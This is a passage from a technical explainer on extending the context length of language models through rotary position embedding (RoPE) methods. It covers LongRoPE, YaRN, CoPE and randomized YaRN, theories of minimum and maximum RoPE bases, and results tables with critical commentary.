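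Without further training, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.5 on books at 32K tokens with this search, compared with 136 for position interpolation. Models that Ding and colleagues trained after stretching scored about 7 on the same collection, so the search prevents performance from collapsing but doesn't replace training.

To reach 2,048K, 512 times the original length, they extended the model in stages:

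1. Search for factors at 128K and 256K.
2. Train for 400 updates with the 128K factors, then 600 with the 256K factors.
3. Search again on the trained model for a further eightfold extension, to 2,048K, without more training.
4. Search once more for 4K and 8K, and switch to those factors when the input is short.

The resulting Llama 2 model found hidden numbers at least 90% of the time at every length tested up to 2,048K. Its perplexity on books fell from 6.81 at 8K to 6.17 at 256K, then rose to 7.08 at 2,048K, which is worse than at 8K. The extension also lowered its MMLU score from 46.6 to 39.6, even with the separate factors for short inputs.

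*LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Microsoft, corrects the earlier method. Ordinary perplexity mostly reflects nearby text, so *LongRoPE2* guides its search by perplexity on "needles" alone, the answer tokens that depend on distant parts of a document. The search also determines where the slow pairs begin. In Llama 3 8B, pair 35 is the first that can't complete a turn in 8,192 tokens, but the search put the boundary at pair 30. The paper attributes this to undertraining, since tokens thousands of positions apart rarely depend on each other in the training data. Pair 30 completes nearly three turns in 8,192 tokens, so the model has seen all of its angles in training, and unfamiliar angles can't be the whole problem. Undertraining could also explain why developers get better results with larger factors than the formulas give.

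The third correction protects performance on short inputs. Shang and colleagues trained one set of weights on short documents with the original RoPE and on long documents with the rescaled version, then switched between the two versions of RoPE according to input length. Llama 3 8B kept over 98.5% of its short-context performance and reached an effective length of 128K after 10 billion tokens of training. They compare this with the 800 billion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1, which overstates the reduction in training for a developer today, because Mellum 2's scores levelled off after 30 billion.

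### What developers use now

Developers still use the 2023 methods. K2-Horizon uses a raised rotary base, DeepSeek-V4 Pro uses YaRN, and Qwen3 uses both. Alibaba raised Qwen3's base during the training on long text.

The main refinement concerns models with sliding windows. A layer that sees only the last 1,024 tokens never meets a longer distance, however long the input, so it has no new angles to avoid. Google left such layers alone in Gemma 3 and applied position interpolation only to the full-attention layers. The Allen Institute for AI did the same in Olmo 3 with YaRN, and JetBrains followed in Mellum 2. At 64K, Kojic and colleagues report these RULER scores for Mellum 2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

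| Change to RoPE | Score at 64K |
|---|---|
| YaRN on full-attention layers only | 0.64 |
| Higher base on all layers | 0.52 |
| None | 0.33 |

JetBrains attributes the gap between the first two rows to the higher base disturbing sliding-window layers that already worked. That is plausible, but the rows differ in method as well as in which layers were changed. JetBrains did not test YaRN on every layer, or a higher base on the full-attention layers alone, so the benefit of changing only some layers remains unmeasured.

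### Practising long positions on short text

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, but a model can be trained on large position numbers using short texts. *PoSE* (2023) splits a short text into chunks and skips position numbers between them. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, spread the skips throughout the text. For an 8K-token text, they might draw 8K positions at random from a range of 24K, sort them and give each token the YaRN rotation for its assigned position. Neighbouring tokens are then three positions apart on average. The range grows during training.

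Their largest gain was on MRCR, the test of finding the right passage in a long conversation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 60 examples of 4K to 8K tokens:

| Method | 8K–16K | 32K–64K | 64K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN at test time only | 30.2 | 24.2 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no YaRN | 96.6 | 54.5 | 31.7 |
| PoSE | 54.5 | 53.6 | 37.5 |
| YaRN in training and testing | 69.2 | 61.9 | 44.1 |
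| Randomized YaRN | 69.2 | 72.8 | 68.8 |

With a fixed range instead of a growing one, the score at 64K to 128K was 58.8. The advantage over ordinary trained YaRN also appeared in Qwen3-14B (81.9 against 55.1) and Olmo 3 7B (19.5 against 11.9). On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents, the advantage was only 1.6 points for the Qwen2.5 model at the same length. Close to the training length, ordinary fine-tuning scored 27 points higher than the method. These were small experiments in fine-tuning for a particular task, so they do not show whether the technique would help in a general extension stage.

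### Slowing pairs to a stop, or leaving rotation out

In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) multiply the speeds of the slowest 20 of the 64 pairs by a weight that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve. The slowest pair therefore stops rotating and compares the content of two tokens regardless of the distance between them. Li, Ren and colleagues argue that an abrupt cut-off would add ripples to the attention score at long range. However, their proof treats the pairs that are cut off as absent from the score, when a stationary pair still contributes to it.

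Llama 3 8B was extended from a context of 8K tokens to 64K by raising the rotary base from 500,000 to 10 million and training on about 21 billion tokens. For contexts beyond 64K, YaRN was added at test time.

| HELMET result | RoPE | Abrupt cut-off | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at 64K | 52.9 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
| Average at 128K | 44.3 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Average at 256K (three tasks) | 14.4 | 18.2 | 28.5 |
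| Summarisation at 64K | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| Synthetic recall at 64K | 97.6 | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Synthetic recall at 256K | 26.1 | 36.9 | 34.0 |

Short-task scores barely changed. Most of the improvement at 64K came from summarisation, and a smaller part came from question answering. Scores on the other three tasks each changed by less than a point. The ordinary model's summarisation score had already dropped from 29 at 8K to 11 at 64K, the length it was trained on. This drop may be due to a weakness in this baseline, so the result needs repeating on other models.

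Some developers omit rotation from whole layers. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) cites 2025 models from Cohere and Meta among those that do this or combine RoPE with sliding windows. Meta's model, Llama 4, alternates between rotated and unrotated layers. A layer without rotation has no angles to rescale. It still receives some information about token order from the rotated layers beneath it and from the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones.

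*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea in a small experimental model trained on 768-token sequences. The model has three rotated sliding-window layers for every unrotated full-attention layer. In the rotated layers, the position count restarts after each window's length, so the angles never go beyond those used in training. A plain restart would make two neighbouring tokens on either side of the restart look almost a full window apart. The harmonic version prevents this by adjusting the rotation speeds so that every pair of dimensions completes a whole number of turns per window. The unrotated layers still have to spread their attention over more tokens as the input grows, which is the problem YaRN's temperature addresses.

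## How the RoPE base limits usable context

Developers who extend a model's context usually raise the base, but *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* reported in 2023 that lowering it also helps. The benefit can be superficial. With a base of 500, the Llama 2 model kept low perplexity but failed at retrieval. Men and colleagues explain that a low base makes the model attend mainly to nearby text, so distant text can't disrupt its predictions. Developers also tended to choose bases far above those given by the NTK-aware formula, which was another sign that unfamiliar angles were not the only problem.

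### A minimum base for each length

Men and colleagues start from the idea that a token should attend more to tokens with similar content than to random ones. They work out how long this preference survives rotation:

1. Treat the entries of a query q as independent random numbers with the same standard deviation, σ. A similar token's key is q plus noise that averages zero. A random token's key comes independently from the same distribution as q.
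2. Rotate the vectors by the distance m between the tokens. The sine terms cancel on average, so in each pair both average scores are a constant times cos(mθᵢ). For the similar token, the constant is the average of the squared entries, added over the pair's two entries. For the random token, it is the square of the average entry, added in the same way.
3. Subtract one from the other. The average square minus the squared average is the variance, σ², so pair i contributes 2σ² cos(mθᵢ).
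4. Add up the pairs:

Average advantage of the similar token = 2σ² Σᵢ cos(mθᵢ)

At distance zero every cosine is 1, so the sum for a 128-entry head is 64. In this theory, the usable length ends where the sum first turns negative, because random tokens then score higher on average than similar ones. No simple formula gives that distance, so Men and colleagues tested bases until they found one that kept the sum from going negative at any distance up to the target length.

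The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference also fits a curve to these minimum bases, where L is the length in tokens:

base = 0.0424 × L^1.628

| Length | Computed minimum base | Base from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 27,000 | 32,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 | 950,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million | 9.1 million |
| 512K | 64 million | 87 million |
| 1M | 510 million | 270 million |

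On the curve, doubling the context length requires about 3.1 times the base. The curve summarises computed bounds, not measured model performance, and at 1M it gives only about half the computed minimum. The minimums rise unevenly, by a factor of 1.8 from 256K to 512K and then by 8 from 512K to 1M. One likely reason is that the search stops at the first base that passes, even though a slightly larger base might fail.

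The base has to grow faster than the context length because of the fast pairs. If a head had infinitely many pairs, the fast ones would cancel out, and the sum would stay positive up to a distance of about 0.62 times the base. A base of 53,000 would then be enough for a 32K context. With only 64 pairs, the fast ones leave a ripple that can push the sum below zero unless the slow pairs outweigh it. At a distance of 4,096 tokens with a base of 10,000, the steady part of the sum is about 2, and the ripple is typically about 4 in either direction. With a base of 500,000, the steady part is about 20, which is enough to outweigh the ripple.

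### Testing the minimum in training

To test the bound, Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Baichuan 2 7B on 32K sequences with six bases: 10,000, 200,000, 900,000, 5 million, 1 billion and 1 trillion. Each run took 1,000 updates, or about 4 billion tokens. Perplexity hardly differed between the bases, but accuracy on Long-eval, the test with many similar sentences, dropped sharply when the base was below the predicted minimum of 640,000. For Llama 2, a base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low Long-eval accuracy.

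These results are good evidence that retrieval needs a larger base than low perplexity does. They give only a rough estimate of the minimum base for retrieval, because no run used a base between 200,000 and 900,000. A true minimum of 300,000 would have produced much the same results.

They also trained a 2B-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens, using 4,096-token sequences and a base of 100. It could retrieve information from only about the last 500 tokens. Fine-tuning it on 32K-token sequences with a base of 10,000 extended this range, though to far less than 32K, and a base of 1 million extended it further. A 7B model fine-tuned with a base of 10,000 had nearly the same range as the 2B model with that base, which suggests that model size did not cause the limit.

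The result for the base of 100 is better evidence that a smaller base shortens usable context than that the theory predicts the limit accurately. At that base, the sum turns negative at a distance of about 60 tokens, so the model retrieved from roughly eight times as far away as the bound allows.

Another experiment compared two ways of extending Llama 2's context to 32K tokens, both of which kept rotation angles within the range covered in training. One used a RoPE base of 5 million. The other slowed the rotation of dimension pairs 44 to 63 by a factor of 8, much as YaRN does, and slowed the faster pairs by less.

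| Method | Long-eval at 15K | Long-eval at 30K | Distances up to 15K with a negative sum | Distances up to 30K with a negative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of 5 million | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow pairs divided by 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 97 | 2,554 |

The original table labels the last two columns as counts of distances where the sum is zero or more. They must count violations instead, because a base of 5 million is well above the minimum for 30K.

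Unfamiliar angles don't easily explain the collapse at 30K, but the bound predicts it. However, the second method did better at 15K, even though its sum was already negative at 97 distances. Retrieval therefore seems to fail when negative sums become common (2,554 distances, or 8.5% of those up to 30K), rather than as soon as one appears.

### Released models below the minimum

Several successful models have bases below the computed minimum for their training length:

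| Model | Base | Longest training length | Minimum base | Base divided by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 10,000 | 2K | 16,000 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 4K | 27,000 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 500,000 | 8K | 84,000 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1 million | 32K | 640,000 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 500,000 | 128K | 7.8 million | 0.06 |
| K2-Horizon | 10 million | 512K | 64 million | 0.16 |

RULER's pass mark is the score of Llama 2 7B at 4K, yet that model's base is well under half the minimum. Llama 3.1 70B has a base of 500,000, which meets the minimum for 16K but not for 32K, yet its effective length on RULER is 64K. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the theory, because Meta also slows Llama 3.1's slow pairs with a separate frequency scaling that the table ignores. Code Llama 7B, with a base of 1 million, also retrieved well at up to 112K, although the minimum even for 64K is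 2.1 million.

Men and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not strict. The calculation covers a single attention layer, but a model has dozens. One layer can copy information from token 1,000 to token 15,000, and a later layer can pass it on to token 30,000, so no single layer has to cover the full distance.

The assumption of equal variances matters at least as much. Without it, each cosine in the sum is weighted by the variance of that pair's entries. A head that learns to put larger numbers in its slow pairs can keep the weighted sum positive far beyond the bound. Some evidence suggests that heads specialise in this way. Chiang and Yogatama, in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, hypothesised that models struggle to use dimensions that rotate through a wide range of angles. In a controlled experiment, they found that applying RoPE left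 certain dimensions little used.

The minimums are also specific to heads of 128 entries. A smaller head would need a higher base, because halving the number of pairs halves the steady part of the sum but shrinks the ripple by only about 30%.

The bound is too lenient in another respect. It requires only that a similar token score higher than a random one on average, by any margin. In a real input, one relevant token competes with tens of thousands of others in the softmax, so a tiny average advantage is unlikely to be enough. The theory starts from the idea that more similar tokens get higher attention scores. Men and colleagues found this pattern in three Llama models on 200 book passages of 1,024 tokens, but they did not repeat the check at the lengths where the theory predicts trouble.

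The minimum base therefore gives developers a useful warning when they choose a base, but a poor estimate of any particular model's effective length.

### A possible maximum

Men and colleagues left open whether a base can be too large. In February 2026, Feilong Liu proposed a ceiling set by the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The slowest pair rotates by about 1/base radians per token. Liu argues that if this step is smaller than the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent, rounding erases it and the pair no longer encodes position. For FP32, the standard 32-bit number format, the ceiling is about 8.4 million.

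He also derives a minimum that depends on the number of layers, N:

base ≥ L / arccos(ε^(1/N))

Here ε is the lowest acceptable product of the slowest pair's cosines across all N layers. With ε at 0.95, Llama 2 7B would need a base of about 72,000 for a 4K context, and a 96-layer model would need 32 million for 1M tokens. Since 32 million is above the ceiling, Liu concludes that such a model is infeasible in FP32.

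Depth therefore makes long context harder in Liu's theory and easier in Men and colleagues' account. The latter is more plausible. Each layer computes new queries and keys and rotates them afresh, and the rotation does not change the value vectors that carry information to the next layer, so it is unclear why the cosines should multiply across layers. Liu supports his formulas by comparing them with published model settings, some of which he inferred, rather than by training models.

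The ceiling doesn't fit the evidence well either. K2-Horizon's base of 10 million is slightly above it. The runs with bases of 1 billion and 1 trillion were far above it, yet their perplexity stayed low, and retrieval dropped at the low end of the range instead. Applied to BF16, a common 16-bit format, the rule would give a ceiling of 128, which even the original base of 10,000 exceeds.

The argument is also wrong about the arithmetic. Software normally calculates an angle by multiplying the position by the rotation speed, not by adding up small steps, and FP32 can accurately represent an angle of a billionth of a radian. Even if the slowest pair stopped rotating, as it does by design in CoPE, the fast pairs would still distinguish neighbouring tokens.

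### Telling tokens apart and telling positions apart

A very large base could have a different cost. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, study what happens to attention scores as the context grows. They prove that two useful properties break down:

- **Preference for nearby tokens:** a key may score higher at a distant position than at a near one.
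- **Consistent relevance:** a key that beats another at one distance may lose to it at a different distance.

In both cases the probability of failure approaches 0.5. The same ripple that limited the minimum base causes this. If the base is fixed and the text keeps getting longer, nearly all pairs eventually turn many times, so the score at a random distance behaves like a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Du and colleagues also prove that a score can stay the same when a token moves or when a different token replaces it.

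Raising the base makes more pairs rotate slowly, which keeps the comparison between two tokens steadier. But a slow pair barely changes from one position to the next, so raising the base also makes positions harder to tell apart. According to the proof, no base preserves both steady comparisons and distinguishable positions as the context grows.

The theorem has assumptions of its own. Wu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, point out that its bell-curve approximation requires that no single pair dominate the score. Their analysis, from September 2026, takes the queries and keys of a trained model as they are, with any mixture of large and small pairs. It measures two failures:

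- **Semantic reversal:** of two keys, the one that scores higher at distance zero scores lower at distance m.
- **Positional insensitivity:** moving a key by one token changes its score by less than a chosen threshold, relative to the overall size of the query-key pairs.

Both depend on how much the fast pairs contribute to the score's magnitude. Suppose the slow pairs favour the right token over a wrong one by a fixed margin, and the fast pairs add random variation. If the margin is twice the standard deviation of that variation, the wrong token scores higher at about 2% of distances. This rises to 16% if the margin equals the standard deviation, and to 50%, which is Du and colleagues' limit, if there is no margin. Shrinking the fast pairs prevents these reversals but also removes most of the difference between adjacent positions.

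As the context grows, pairs that counted as slow begin to count as fast. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys can't avoid both failures beyond some length. That length depends on the base, on how often the user tolerates a reversal and on how small a change counts as insensitivity, so the theorem does not give one maximum context for RoPE.

It also applies to one comparison in one head of one layer. Some of a model's many heads could track content while others track position, but in experiments by Du and colleagues, multiple heads and layers did not overcome the limits. Still, a high failure rate for individual scores doesn't translate directly into wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B scores about two thirds on RULER at 128K, well above what guessing would give.

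### Adjusting the fast pairs in working models

Wu and colleagues also changed the balance between fast and slow pairs in two trained models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without retraining them. They measured both failures, reversal and insensitivity, on 49 task settings. They weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation where reversal looked like the larger problem, and strengthened the fast pairs where insensitivity did. They changed only the 5% or 10% of heads that mattered most for the task.

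Accuracy rose on 63% of the settings for Qwen and 65% for Llama, by up to 20 and 25 percentage points. These figures overstate what a user could expect, because they use the best of several adjustments, chosen on the same examples as the reported gains. Many settings had only 25 examples, so one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 4 points. The 25-point gain came from a test with 12 examples, in which Llama went from none correct to three. With a slightly weaker or stronger adjustment, it got one correct.

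Gains were smaller but more believable on larger samples. On 150 examples of finding a topic in a conversation, the best adjustment raised Qwen from 58% to 66% and Llama from 74% to 80%. Too strong an adjustment, multiplying the fast pairs by 2.5 in 5% of Llama's heads, cut its score on a basic question-answering task from 97.5% to zero. The balance between pairs clearly affects a whole model's performance, but the experiments provide little evidence about the far end of a 128K window because most of these inputs were 16K tokens or shorter.

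The two failures also seem to affect different tasks. Compared with the other settings, reasoning tasks were more prone to reversal, and retrieval tasks with several similar targets were more prone to insensitivity. The 49 settings ranked similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.66, but finding the item next to a given one was among the settings most prone to reversal in Qwen and in the lower half in Llama. If the pattern holds at longer lengths, raising the base should help more with reasoning over long texts than with picking one item out of many similar ones.
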